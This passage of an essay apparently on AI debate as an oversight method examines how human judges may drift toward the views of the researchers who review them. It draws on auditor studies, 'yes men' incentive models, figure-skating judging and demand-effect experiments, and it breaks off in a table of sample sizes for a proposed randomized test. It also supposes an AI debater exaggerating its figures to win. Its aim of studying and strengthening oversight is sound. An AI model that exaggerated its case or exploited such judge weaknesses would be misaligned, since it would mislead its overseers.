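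The 58% figure probably overstates how often beliefs changed. People seldom give exactly the same answers twice, and someone who happens to pick an extreme answer the first time will tend to pick a milder one later, regardless of the group. This can look like a lasting move towards the group. Levitan and Verhulst argue that they avoided the problem by varying the group's opinions at random. That helps, but a student at the end of a scale can still move in only one direction. A control group that answered three times without hearing anyone else would have shown how much movement to expect anyway. The difference between meeting a group and seeing its answers on a screen is safer evidence, because random drift should be about equal in both conditions. But this comparison covers only what students said in the session, so the immediate effect is better established than the lasting one.

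These experiments suggest that asking a judge privately may not reveal their original opinion, because the opinion itself may have changed. Cialdini's participants had little at stake and hardly any time to think. A debate judge's situation is more like those in which opinions stayed changed, because the judge reads a long exchange of arguments and may then write about it.

### Where the influence enters an auditor's work

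Auditors are the professionals whose position most resembles a debate judge's. They examine a company's accounts, form a view, and hand the work to a more senior reviewer, often a partner in the firm, whose opinion they may already know. Experiments with auditors can also test whether the reviewer's opinion changes which evidence they look for, how they weigh the evidence they have, or only what they report.

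In *Accountability Demands and the Auditor's Evidence Search Strategy* (Turner, 2001), auditors assessed whether a client company's customers would pay what they owed. Some had a reviewer who disliked time spent looking for evidence against the client's explanations, some had one who worried that auditors accepted such explanations too readily, and others had one who had expressed no particular concern. Auditors in the first group examined fewer pieces of evidence than the rest and kept closer to the client's leads. Those who didn't know their reviewer's preference generally behaved as if the reviewer was sceptical, which fits Tetlock's idea that people prepare for objections when they don't know their audience's views.

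Turner's reviewers expressed preferences about how to do the work but did not ask for a particular conclusion. A quality team that praises judges for speed could therefore influence verdicts without having an opinion about hospital beds. Turner also found that auditors who had to choose an action examined fewer items, and spent less time on each, than auditors who only had to state a belief. Picking the winner of a debate seems closer to choosing an action than to stating a belief.

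The two AI systems in a debate do most of the searching, so the judge has less room to go wrong than an auditor does. But the judge still decides how carefully to read each turn, whether to check a quotation, and sometimes which questions to ask the debaters. A hospital judge who thinks the team favours yes might check the source of every figure from the no side and accept the yes side's figures unchecked. If the yes side has exaggerated how many years of life its policy would save, this judge may never find out.

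*Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review* (Wilks, 2002) examined how knowing a partner's view affects the way auditors weigh evidence. The auditors judged whether a company was a going concern, meaning that it could be expected to stay in business. Some learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Almost the same comparison could show whether debate judges who conform are taking a shortcut or changing their thinking. Compared with auditors who learned the partner's view late, those who learned it early rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with that view, and their final judgments agreed with it more.

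The most natural explanation for the effect of timing is that auditors who already knew the partner's view when they read the accounts interpreted the same evidence differently. The effect is hard to explain as a shortcut. Nor does it seem to be sensible learning from an experienced colleague, because a partner's opinion is some evidence about whether a company will survive, but it is equally good evidence whether auditors hear it before or after reading the accounts.

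Another possible explanation is that auditors who knew the partner's view before rating the evidence slanted their ratings on purpose, then felt bound to reach a matching conclusion. Auditors who learned the view later had already rated the evidence honestly and would have had to contradict themselves to please the partner. Even so, the early group would have reached its final judgment through distorted ratings, and asking for the judgment again in private might not undo the distortion. Comparing the two groups also measures only the extra effect of knowing in advance, since auditors who learned late may have adjusted their answers too.

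Brown's advertising managers seem to fit here as well. When they had to justify their predictions, they relied on the evidence their own part of the business trusted. The experimenter supplied all of them with research data, so they had no search for evidence that could be biased. However, the evidence for how they weighed the data is their stated predictions. A manager who privately thought the data worthless but gave a number that was easy to defend would look much the same as one who had been convinced.

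The hospital judge might weigh the arguments in a biased way by finding the one for equal treatment "a bit abstract" and the one for saving more years of life "practical". Neither description is false, so nobody could point to a mistake, whereas an auditor who wrongly concludes that a company can stay in business may at least see it fail.

Telling judges that they will have to justify their verdicts may not stop them from distorting the evidence. People often distort new information in favour of whichever option they tentatively prefer. In the experiment reported in *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, accountability somewhat reduced this distortion among salespeople but made no difference among auditors, who distorted the evidence less overall. A hint from the research team could give a judge a tentative preference, and the judge could then distort the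 debaters' arguments in the same way.

Supervisors do not seem to expect this problem. In Wilks's second experiment, auditors predicted that subordinates would agree with their supervisors, but did not expect more agreement when subordinates learned the supervisor's view earlier. A research team that made the same mistake would guard against flattery in the final vote but worry little about what it says at the briefing.

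### What a private second vote would catch

The simplest way to apply the private test to debate is to let judges vote twice. Each judge first gives a verdict that the research team can see, then votes again on an anonymous form. Using the second vote as the result corrects the verdicts of judges who knew which side had convinced them but reported the other.

But the secret vote draws on the same reading of the same transcript. A judge who never checked the figures for yes still hasn't checked them, and a judge who gave too little weight to the argument for equal treatment will probably do so again. Suppose that 100 judges who know nothing about the team's view read the hospital debate, and 50 vote yes. Another 100 similar judges learn beforehand that the team favours yes. Of these, 70 vote yes when the team can see their votes, and 62 vote yes in secret. The secret vote corrects for the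 8 judges who misreported their conclusions, but there are still 12 more yes votes than there would have been without the hint. A team that had only the second group's results would see a drop from 70 to 62 and might reasonably, but wrongly, take 62 as the judges' independent opinion.

Even the reporting error may not disappear completely. Wood points out that people who have answered in public often give a similar answer in private because they have already given it. They may infer their opinion from what they said, or their first answer may be the one that comes to mind. Asking for the secret vote before the public one would avoid this. Given what Higgins and Rholes found about slanted descriptions, it would also be wise to collect the secret vote before the judge writes a reason for the team to read.

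Judges also have to believe that the vote is private. If they suspect that the team can trace the form to them, or that their pay still depends on the answer, they have good reason to repeat their public verdict. An audience can also influence people when it is absent. In a study by Baldwin and Holmes that Wood describes, women who had spent time thinking about two older relatives later said they did not much like a sexually explicit text, in what they thought was an unrelated task. A judge who has just spent an hour imagining how the team would react to each argument may still be influenced by the team when voting privately.

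The two votes can also differ for reasons other than conformity. Judges change their minds for no particular reason, especially on close questions, and some may take less care over a vote that nobody will see. Wood cites evidence that people give more thoughtful answers in public when they feel accountable for them. The team would therefore need some judges to vote twice in private, to see how often verdicts change without an audience. Random changes should go in both directions, whereas changes due to conformity should mostly be away from the team's side when judges vote in private.

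To measure how its view affects the way judges search for and weigh arguments, the team would need some judges who read the debate without knowing that view. It could then compare their private votes with those of judges who did know. Asking judges whether the team had influenced them would be a poor substitute, because a judge who secretly disagreed might admit it, but one whose reading of the debate had changed would have no hidden disagreement to report.

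## Why a judge rewarded for agreement reports the evaluator's view

Tetlock attributed conformity to a wish for approval and a dislike of mental effort. Economists have shown that people with neither trait can conform too. Suppose the hospital judge enjoys reading debates and doesn't care whether the research team likes the verdict, but the team pays a bonus when the judge's scores are close to its own. A judge who wants the bonus has a reason to work out what the team thinks and report something closer to it.

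### Why a sensible employer would reward agreement

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, the economist Canice Prendergast (1993) explained how a firm could end up paying for agreement without wanting flattery. In the basic model, as restated in the blog post *Why Yes Men*, a boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can study the problem, and harder work makes the employee's estimate more accurate. The boss has an estimate too, but a rougher one. The boss could reward the employee for being close to the right answer if it were going to come out later. Otherwise, the boss can only compare the employee's answer with the rough estimate, and so has to pay the employee for being close to that estimate.

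This is a reasonable way to get people to work, because a careful estimate will usually be closer to the boss's than a careless one. It goes wrong once the employee can find out what the boss thinks, because the employee can then earn money by studying the boss instead of the problem, which may be easier.

Most businesses avoid the worst of this because they eventually find out the facts, such as whether a product sells. The hospital debate offers no such check, so a team that wants to pay for good judging and not just for time spent will be tempted to use its own answer as the standard.

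### A worked illustration

A simple numerical illustration, which is not Prendergast's own model, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the judge scores the hospital debate from 0 (the yes side clearly won) to 100 (the no side clearly won), and assume for the moment that a correct score exists. The judge forms an estimate, s, from the transcript, and its errors have variance (average squared error) S. The evaluator also has an estimate, with independent errors of variance M. The judge cannot see the evaluator's estimate and has only a rough version of it, w, pieced together from remarks at the briefing. This rough version contains additional error with variance W. Before reading anything, the judge considers every score equally likely (a flat prior).

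When two estimates have independent errors, the most accurate average of them gives each one a weight proportional to the variance of the other. An honest judge is trying to find the correct score. For that purpose s has variance S, while w has variance M + W, because it contains the evaluator's errors as well as the blurring. So:

honest weight on w = S / (S + M + W)

Now suppose that the judge's pay falls with the squared distance between the report and the evaluator's estimate. This judge does best by predicting the evaluator's estimate. For that purpose w is off only by the blurring, W. The judge's own reading, s, is off by S + M, because the judge and the evaluator both make errors. So:

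weight on w when pay depends on closeness = (S + M) / (S + M + W)

Let S = 100, M = 400 and W = 500. The judge is then typically off by about 10 points and the evaluator by about 20. The judge's own reading is 70, in favour of no, and the remarks at the briefing suggest the evaluator is at about 40. An honest judge gives w a weight of 0.1 and reports 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67. A judge rewarded for closeness to the evaluator's view gives w a weight of 0.5 and reports 55.

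The honest judge also shifts its score 3 points toward the evaluator's opinion, because that opinion is some evidence about the correct score. The other 12 points of the rewarded judge's shift come from the reward for agreement.

How far the two reports differ depends on how well the judge can see the evaluator's view. The last column below shows how much more reward a judge gets for reading carefully (S = 100) than for skimming (S = 400), as a share of what that difference would be if the judge had no idea what the evaluator thought.

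| What the judge knows of the evaluator's view | W | Honest report | Report when pay depends on closeness | Reward for careful reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what it is | 0 | 64 | 40 | 0% |
| A clear hint | 100 | 65 | 45 | 2% |
| A vague hint | 500 | 67 | 55 | 19% |
| Hardly anything | 4,500 | 69.4 | 67 | 76% |
| Nothing | Grows without limit | 70 | 70 | 100% |

When W is zero, the judge who wants the bonus repeats the evaluator's number, and reading the debate earns nothing. As W grows without limit, both judges report what they read in the transcript. Even with the vague hint, careful reading earns only about a fifth of what it otherwise would. A secret second vote could recover the 67 from a judge who read carefully and reported 55, but not from a judge who skimmed because careful reading earned too little.

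A judge rewarded for agreement who has to name a winner will name the side the evaluator is more likely to favour. With the vague hint, that side is still "no", since 55 is above the midpoint. It becomes "yes" once W drops below 250. The honest judge names "no" throughout the table.

The gap between the two weights is M / (S + M + W), so it disappears if the evaluator never makes errors, because paying the judge for closeness to a perfect evaluator would be the same as paying for the truth. The distortion therefore comes from the evaluator's mistakes, which the judge is paid to reproduce. For a given hint, the distortion is larger when the evaluator is less reliable.

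The evaluator would have trouble noticing this. In the example with the vague hint, the honest judge's report has an average squared error of 90, compared with 100 for a judge who ignores the hint and 250 for one who chases the bonus. Measured against the evaluator's own estimate, the average squared difference is 410 for the honest judge and 250 for the one chasing the bonus. A team that kept the judges who agreed with it most would therefore keep the less accurate judge.

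On a value question, one may doubt that any correct score exists, which makes the honest report harder to define. If the team's opinion is no evidence about how to weigh years of life, an honest judge should stay at 70. The report favored by the reward for agreement is still 55, because it depends only on the typical distance between the judge's view and the evaluator's and on the amount of blurring, not on a correct score. Doubts about moral truth therefore don't change the incentive and, if anything, widen the gap between the rewarded report and the honest one.

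Real judges presumably care about more than the bonus. A judge who gave equal weight to being accurate and to being close to the evaluator would report 61, halfway between 67 and 55. In this model, caring about accuracy only reduces conformity, in proportion to how much the judge cares. The model may be too pessimistic for debate, where a judge names a winner. People willing to lower a score from 67 to 61 may balk at declaring that the side they found weaker had won.

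### Whether people respond to the incentive

Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, tested a similar situation in a laboratory. Managers saw how well workers had done at a task and what opinions they held, then assigned them unequal payments. In one version, workers learned the manager's opinion and could change their own before the manager decided. In another, they could also change their opinion, but chance determined the payments. Agreeing could not raise workers' pay in that version, so any change they made measured conformity without a financial motive.

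A worker may adopt a manager's opinion for reasons other than money, such as deference, so subtracting the changes under random payment leaves roughly the part due to the incentive. Robin and colleagues found high levels of ingratiation, but the managers in their experiment were free to reward whatever they liked. The boss in Prendergast's model rewards agreement for lack of a better measure, and the experiment does not show how often real employers are in that position.

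Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, because workers whose pay doesn't depend on agreement have no reason to slant their reports. The firm then loses the effort that the incentive would have produced. Research teams that approve and pay everyone who finishes a study have more or less done the same. Prendergast also expected yes men to lead to more centralized decisions. If subordinates mostly repeat the boss's opinion, the boss has less reason to delegate to them, and a research team in that position might do just as well deciding the debates itself.

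Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that firms don't have to choose, because a well-designed contract can get a worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. In the illustration, the team could try something similar by asking the judge for two numbers, the judge's own reading and the judge's impression of the team's view. The team would combine them using the weights above and reward the judge according to how well the combination predicted the team's estimate. The judge would gain nothing by shading either number, and the team could read off the 70. But to set the weights, the team would have to know how large everyone's errors are, including its own, and it can't measure them on a value question. Even this scheme would not reward the judge for reading the debate if the judge knew the team's view exactly.

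*Why Yes Men* raises a different objection to Prendergast's model. Bosses with yes men typically make their opinions clear, but the model implies that a boss who pays subordinates for closeness to his own opinion should hide it until the last possible moment, as does the last column of the table. One explanation in the post is that most bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them in the same way. A manager looks like a fool to his superiors if his subordinates all disagree with him, so he makes sure his subordinates know what he thinks. A contractor's quality team could be in this position. If its client compares the judges' verdicts with the client's own answers, the team gains by letting the judges know what those answers are likely to be. The post offers no data for this explanation, and a boss might talk openly simply because teams work better when people share what they know.

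### Matching the majority

A team with no opinion of its own can create the same incentive by scoring judges against each other. *Why Yes Men* notes that a boss with several employees can also reward each of them for giving an estimate close to the others'. A team would do the equivalent for verdicts by giving a judge a bonus, or a higher rating, whenever it sides with the majority of the panel.

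Suppose a judge privately favours no but thinks there is a 70% chance that most of the panel will say yes. Voting yes earns the bonus for agreement 70% of the time and voting no only 30%, so a judge who wants the bonus should vote yes. The judge's own opinion matters only as a clue to what the others will say. Unlike some scoring rules, a simple count of matches cannot reward an honest minority answer.

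Larger panels strengthen the incentive to conform. Suppose a judge thinks each of the others will independently vote yes with 60% probability. If the judge is rewarded for matching one other judge, answering yes will succeed 60% of the time. If the reward depends on matching the majority, yes will succeed about 68% of the time with five other judges and about 85% with 25. A team that adds judges to make its standard more reliable may therefore give every dissenter a strong reason to hide their view, even if the panel leans only slightly one way.

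The judges may expect a majority for an answer that none of them privately favours. If every judge favours no but believes that the others will say yes, all of them will vote yes. Each then receives the bonus and takes the unanimous result as proof of having guessed right. Given how the others voted, none of them would have done better by voting honestly. The panel could just as easily have settled on no. Its choice may depend on something trivial that everyone noticed, such as a remark at the briefing. The remark can have this effect even if no judge thinks the team will reward agreement with it, as long as each thinks the other judges heard it too.

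Agreement with a panel can still be a reasonable standard. Suppose ten other judges score the hospital debate honestly, each with independent errors of variance 100. Their errors partly cancel, so the error in their average has a variance of only 10. If the judge's pay depends on closeness to that average, and the other numbers stay as before, an honest judge reports 65.1 and one seeking the bonus reports 64.6, a difference too small to matter much.

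This result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the ten are all hospital managers, and their work has shifted all their scores by the same amount, an error with a variance of 400. Averaging cannot remove this shared error, so the variance of the average is 410, and the bonus moves a judge from outside the profession by about 12 points, as much as with the single evaluator. The calculation also assumed that the ten were honest, which is unlikely if the team pays them in the same way.

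### Skating judges and the panel average

Figure skating has long had something like majority scoring. A panel of judges marks each performance, and officials later assess the judges partly by how well their marks agree with those of the rest of the panel. The economist Jungmin Lee studied the effect of this in *Outlier Aversion in Subjective Evaluation* (2008), using data from world championships. Lee hypothesized that judges avoid giving marks far from everyone else's because such marks count against them.

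Lee tested this in two ways, first by following individual judges from one performance to the next. Judges who wanted a good record of agreement would mark closer to the panel after straying from it, while judges who only reported what they saw would have no reason to. Lee found that judges adjusted their marks within a competition to reach a target level of agreement with the panel.

This pattern alone could have an innocent explanation, since judges may learn the day's standard from each other. In *Difficulty Bias in Figure Skating*, Cheng and Gonzalez describe a system common in judged sports, in which judges submit their marks and then see the panel's average for the same performance. They cite research in which gymnastics judges adapted their marks to their colleagues', and similar work in synchronized swimming. A judge who sees that the panel is stricter than expected might sensibly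 become stricter, even with no career at stake.

Lee's other test helps to separate the effect of incentives from that of learning. After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union, the sport's governing body, stopped publishing which judge had given which mark and began to leave out some judges' marks at random. Lee found that the spread of marks across the panel depended on the system for assessing judges. If judges agreed only because they were learning from each other, changing how officials assessed them should not have affected the spread.

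The test is imperfect because the ISU changed other things at the same time. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, reports that panels at major championships grew from 9 judges to 14 immediately after the scandal. Zitzewitz found that the spread of marks was broadly similar before and after the change, except that the highest mark was further above the median afterwards. Judges may have become less afraid of standing out, but the larger panel alone could also explain the difference. The evidence that judges aimed for agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much the assessment system contributed.

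*Extreme Sports Evaluation* (Lee, 2004), an earlier version of the study, estimated that agreement-seeking removed at least 14% of the information in the marks, so the marks left out some of what the judges noticed about the skating. The figure depends on Lee's statistical model and can't be assumed to hold for debates. But it contradicts the common practice in personnel management of treating agreement between raters as a sign that their ratings are valid, since judges who each give the mark they expect from the others will agree closely.

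Skating judges favored their compatriots despite pressure to agree with the rest of the panel. Before the 2018 Winter Olympics, BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* found that judges gave skaters from their own country an average of 3.4 points more than the rest of the panel did. By then the International Skating Union (ISU) was using an algorithm to flag marks outside a "corridor" around the average of the other judges. When the reporters rebuilt the algorithm from public documents, it flagged barely 1% of technical marks and an even smaller share of artistic ones. It also checked each performance separately, so it could not detect a judge who gave a small boost every time. A former ISU committee member said that judges knew "how to play within that band".

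A debate judge who names a winner has no such band within a single debate, but may have one across many. If the team drops anyone who agrees with the majority less than 80% of the time, a judge can dissent in one debate out of five without being dropped. This allows honest dissent in the cases the judge feels most strongly about, but it equally allows dissent from a judge with a personal agenda.

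Skating judges also had a second evaluator to think about. National federations choose the judges, and in earlier work Zitzewitz found that they tended to select those with the largest past bias towards their own country. In ski jumping, where a central body does the choosing, it picked judges with the smallest. Biased judges may have been pleasing their federations, or the federations may simply have picked people who already favoured their own skaters. In either case, the mark on the scoreboard partly reflected who controlled the judge's next appointment. (Hiding the judges' names did not reduce national bias, which if anything rose slightly.)

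Rewarding judges for agreement is most awkward when the majority is corrupt. Until 2002, a skater whom five of the nine judges ranked first would win, even if the other four ranked the same skater last. In the Olympic scandal, five judges allegedly agreed in advance to put a Russian pair first. Five judges acting together could thus decide the result and make the other four look like outliers. One judge told BuzzFeed News that somebody who stays out of such a deal "can look like they're biased when in fact they are not." Debate judges are unlikely to trade votes, but if five of them took the same hint from a briefing, the other four would also look like outliers.

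Better statistics can make agreement a fairer measure. *Judging the Judges* (2018) studied marks in eight sports and found that, in all of them except dressage, judges agree more closely about outstanding and terrible performances than about mediocre ones. A gap between one judge's mark and the others' may therefore be normal for an average routine but alarming for a brilliant one, and a scoring system can allow for this when it compares judges with their peers over the long term. A team could do the same for debates by penalizing dissent less on questions that usually divide people. This would protect a judge who is in the minority on hospital beds. But the system would still measure judges against their peers, so it could not detect an error that most of them shared.

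### Looking like a good judge

A judge who wants a reputation for competence may conform even when nobody rewards or counts agreement. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care how the labour market sees them may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves. This behaviour, which economists call reputational herding, is rational for the managers but bad for everyone else.

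In the original model, able managers' information tends to point the same way because they all see parts of the same truth. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, identifies this correlation as the key assumption. Poor managers see only noise, which is independent from one manager to the next. When two managers make the same choice, observers therefore become more confident that both are able. If the second manager departs from the first one's choice, both look worse. In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that the model produces herding even without this correlation, except in special cases.

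The correlation may not be needed, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the research team thinks there is an 80% chance that yes is the right answer in the hospital debate. It also thinks that half of all judges are good and pick the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half guess. If a judge votes yes, the team should raise its estimate that the judge is good from 50% to about 60%. If the judge votes no, the estimate should fall to about 34%. The team is reasoning fairly from its beliefs and would truthfully deny that it punishes dissent. But a judge who foresees how the team will update its estimate and wants to be invited back has a good reason to vote yes.

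Events may restore a dissenter's lost reputation if the question is factual, but the team's first impression is likely to stand if the question is about values. A well-argued written reason could help by showing the dissenter's competence apart from the verdict, provided that the team reads it and can respect an argument it disagrees with.

Herding also protects people when things go wrong. Tetlock and Mellers describe fund managers who stay close to the consensus because "they can't fire all of us", and list this among the dangers of holding analysts responsible for events they cannot control. A debate judge has a milder form of the same incentive. If the hospital verdict appalls the public, a judge who voted with eight colleagues can point to them, but the only dissenter has to defend that vote alone.

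## What judges infer about the researchers, and how to measure its effect

A judge can conform only to an opinion they know or think they know. Most research teams won't announce what they think about the question being debated, so the judge has to guess. The guess may be wrong, and the judge may not act on it, but researchers can measure how much the guess changes the verdict.

### How a judge guesses the team's opinion

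Orne (1962) argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that people who take part in an experiment try to work out what the researchers hope to find and then behave in a way that supports it. A change in someone's answers caused by such a guess is called a demand effect. Orne listed many possible clues, including rumours about the study, the recruitment text, the experimenter, the laboratory and anything the staff say. The procedure can also be a clue, because someone who takes the same test before and after a treatment will realize that the researchers expect a change.

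The hospital judge may never meet the team but can still guess its views. A "Centre for Health Economics" sounds more likely to count years of life than an "Institute for Ageing and Human Rights". The recruitment text might invite people to "help make hospitals more efficient". The questions "Should scarce beds go to the patients who will benefit longest?" and "Should hospitals turn older patients away?" describe much the same policy, but a judge would expect the person who wrote the first version to favour it. The choice of topics is also a clue, since a team that sets eight debates about age limits in medicine probably thinks something is wrong with the current rules.

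Practice feedback is likely to be the strongest of these clues, because it shows the judge how the team reacts to a verdict. Suppose the judge sides with equal treatment in a practice debate about transplants, and a reviewer comments, "Think more about long-term benefit." The reviewer may only have meant that the judge overlooked an argument, but the judge could easily read the comment as a correction. (Written guidelines and answer checks can be more direct still.)

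Several weak clues can together make a judge fairly confident about which answer the team favours. Suppose the judge starts by thinking the team is equally likely to favour yes or no, and that each clue has a 65% chance of pointing to the team's real opinion. Each clue that points to yes then multiplies the odds of yes by 65/35, or about 1.86. After two such clues the judge is 78% sure that the team favours yes, and after four, 92%. This assumes that the clues are independent. If the same person wrote the recruitment text and the questions, a judge who counts them as separate clues will be too confident.

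A judge's verdict can shift towards a view that nobody on the team holds, and the team may have no opinion. Only the clues that participants notice can affect them, as Orne pointed out, and people with different backgrounds notice different things. If half the judges guess that the team favours yes and half guess that it favours no, their errors may cancel out in the final tally, but clear clues will push most judges the same way.

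### Wanting the study to work

Orne had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. Participants got a stack of some 2,000 sheets of random numbers, and each sheet required 224 additions. The experimenter took away their watches, told them to keep working, and gave up waiting for them to stop after five and a half hours. Others worked for several hours even though the instructions on a card were to tear up every sheet they finished. When asked about it later, participants said, for example, that it must have been a test of endurance.

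These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, and they show that people will follow strange instructions, not that they will change their opinions. But Orne thought participants had a more general motive, which was to be "good subjects" who make a useful contribution. They often ask afterwards whether they ruined the experiment. In one of his earlier studies, the predicted effect appeared only in people who could state the hypothesis.

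Orne believed that people are unaware of much of this. He also described a "pact of ignorance" in which participants don't admit they saw through the study, because they know researchers may throw out their data, and researchers don't press them, because they don't want to lose the data.

He also suspected that hints work best when they are clear but not obvious. People who know exactly what the experimenter wants may lean the other way because they are trying to be honest. If he was right, a casual remark at the briefing could influence the hospital judge more than the team openly stating its opinion.

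### Announcing the expected answer

Direct tests have mostly found smaller effects than Orne's account suggests. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published political science experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 respondents, and told some of them the hypothesis beforehand. In one experiment, people read about a welfare claimant who was either unlucky (injured at work) or lazy, then said whether they would restrict access to welfare. The hypothesis was that people who read about the unlucky man would be more generous.

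Knowing the hypothesis did not make people's answers fit it better in this experiment or any of the others. In two of the experiments, Mummolo and Peterson told different groups to expect opposite results, which also made no difference. They also cite a study in which White and colleagues varied the apparent race and gender of the researcher in a consent form and detected no effect on the results.

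The researchers then offered some respondents 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the offer increased the measured effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about going to war with democracies and by 5 points, which was only borderline significant, in the welfare experiment. Among respondents supplied by the survey company Qualtrics, even the money had no detectable effect. Many people were not paying attention. In the first survey, stating the hypothesis outright raised the share who could later pick it from a list by only 14 to 19 points.

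de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, pushed participants in both directions to see how far they would move. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and eleven standard tasks from economics. In the "dictator game", for example, each person received a dollar and chose how much of it to give to a stranger. Some read that the researchers expected people shown these instructions to give more than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expected them to give less. The first group gave 38 cents on average and the second 32 cents. A stronger version began "You will do us a favor if you give more", or less, and the averages were then 43 and 25 cents.

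Averaged over all eleven tasks, the gap between the two groups was 0.13 standard deviations with the weak wording and 0.6 with the strong wording. Yet when de Quidt and colleagues asked participants what result the researchers wanted, the two wordings changed their answers by about the same amount. People who read the weak wording mostly knew what the researchers wanted but had less reason to provide it. So a judge's conformity may depend less on knowing the team's opinion than on thinking that the team cares about the verdict. The evidence for this is indirect, because participants could only say whether the researchers wanted a high or a low number, not how sure they were, and the strong wording may also have made them surer.

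Later work has also found modest responses. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, used the strong wording to try to distort four well-known results, first with 236 students and then with larger online samples. They could not eliminate or reverse any result that had a clear direction. But online they created a difference between two conditions where there should have been none. A close debate resembles this last case, since a small influence can decide it.

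*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies and finds an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. The effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.46, a moderate shift away from the hypothesis, and 0.89, a large shift towards it, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. This is reassuring for economics experiments, but few participants in them have much to lose by disappointing the researcher.

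### Why debate judges may respond more

There are reasons to expect larger demand effects among debate judges, but no published experiment seems to have tested for them among people who rate the output of AI systems.

One reason is that a judge can please the team more easily than a survey respondent can. Each respondent in Mummolo and Peterson's welfare experiment saw only one version of the story. To help the researchers, someone who read about the lazy man had to realize that other people were reading about an unlucky one, and answer more harshly than usual. A judge who thinks the team favours yes only has to vote yes. Mummolo and Peterson also measured whether the gap between answers to the two versions grew. If knowing the hypothesis had made everyone equally more generous, the gap would have stayed the same and they would not have counted the change as a demand effect, but in a debate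 the problem is this kind of overall shift in judges' answers.

Judges may also depend more on the person they are trying to please than online survey workers do, since those workers can finish a five-minute survey for one researcher and start another for someone else. A judge who spends months on one project has an evaluator who can end the work, and gets enough feedback to learn what that evaluator likes. The risk of disagreeing varies between projects. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two projects from 2022 that collected human ratings to train AI models. Ouyang and colleagues took agreement into account when choosing raters. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did not, and banned only a few people whose work was very poor, so a rater with an unusual opinion had less to fear on their project.

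People may also have weaker opinions about value questions than researchers assume. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often form a preference on the spot from cues in the context, and that this is common in the value judgments that matter most for AI. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets, the majority view of whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Someone without a settled opinion about hospital beds has little basis for resisting a hint of what the researchers think, though the study did not test whether these raters were following the researchers.

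The 1989 accountability experiment is consistent with this. Knowing the partner's politics moved the students who wrote first about twice as far apart as asking for a favour moved the participants in de Quidt and colleagues' study. This may be because the students expected to meet the partner. The comparison is rough because the groups of students were small.

Some evidence suggests that dependence on the researchers' approval has little effect. De Quidt and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers, who need good approval ratings to get jobs, responded to the signals about as much as members of a representative survey panel did, with a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations. If dependence mattered, the workers should have responded more. Perhaps they did not believe that anyone would reject their work for keeping 70 cents of a dollar. Or perhaps dependence matters little until someone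 ties the reward to a particular answer, as Mummolo and Peterson did with their 25 cents.

Another of their results suggests that value questions are a hard case. In a task where people pressed two keys repeatedly, the strong wording changed their effort by 0.78 standard deviations when their score earned them nothing, but by only 0.23 when they received a cent for every 100 points. Paying people for their score apparently left less room for pleasing the researchers. Judges of the hospital debate can't be paid this way, because the debate has no such score.

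### A randomized test for debate judges

The method of pushing people in both directions also works for debates. The team would choose a debate, say the one about hospital beds, find reviewers who sincerely favour yes and others who sincerely favour no, and randomly assign each judge to one of the two groups. Before reading the transcript, judges would learn what their reviewers think, but not why. The transcript, the pay and the consequences of a bad review would be the same for everyone. If 60% of judges vote yes when their reviewers favour yes, and 40% do when their reviewers favour no, the reviewers' opinion has moved the vote by 20 points.

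AISI has called for experiments roughly like this, in which researchers make small changes to an oversight method and see how much the outcome changes. Adding a sentence about the reviewers is a very small change, and it does not affect which side argued better.

The information has to be true. The reviewers must exist, hold the opinions the team attributes to them and review the verdicts. Deceiving judges raises an ethical problem, and judges who suspect a trick will ignore what they read, so the test will miss conformity that occurs in real projects. De Quidt and colleagues had a similar difficulty, because they could hardly expect the same people to give both more and less. They solved it by referring to "participants who are shown these instructions". The instructions included the signal, so the researchers really did expect each group to move in the direction stated.

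Random assignment deals with two of the innocent explanations for agreement. Judges who already favoured yes are equally likely to be in either group, and all the judges follow the same rules. But some judges may reasonably treat the reviewers' opinion as evidence. To allow for this, the team could add two groups who learn the same opinions but are told, truthfully, that the reviewers will never see their verdict. If the reviewers' opinion moves votes by 20 points when the reviewers will see the verdict and by 5 when they won't, about 15 points come from judges expecting the reviewers to see it.

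The number of judges required depends on how small an effect the team wants to be able to detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is (80% power). If p₁ and p₂ are the shares voting yes in the two groups, the number of judges needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

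The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 60% and 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or a sample size of about 94 per group.

| Yes votes, reviewers favour yes | Yes votes, reviewers favour no | Judges per group | Similar in size to |
|---|---|---|---|
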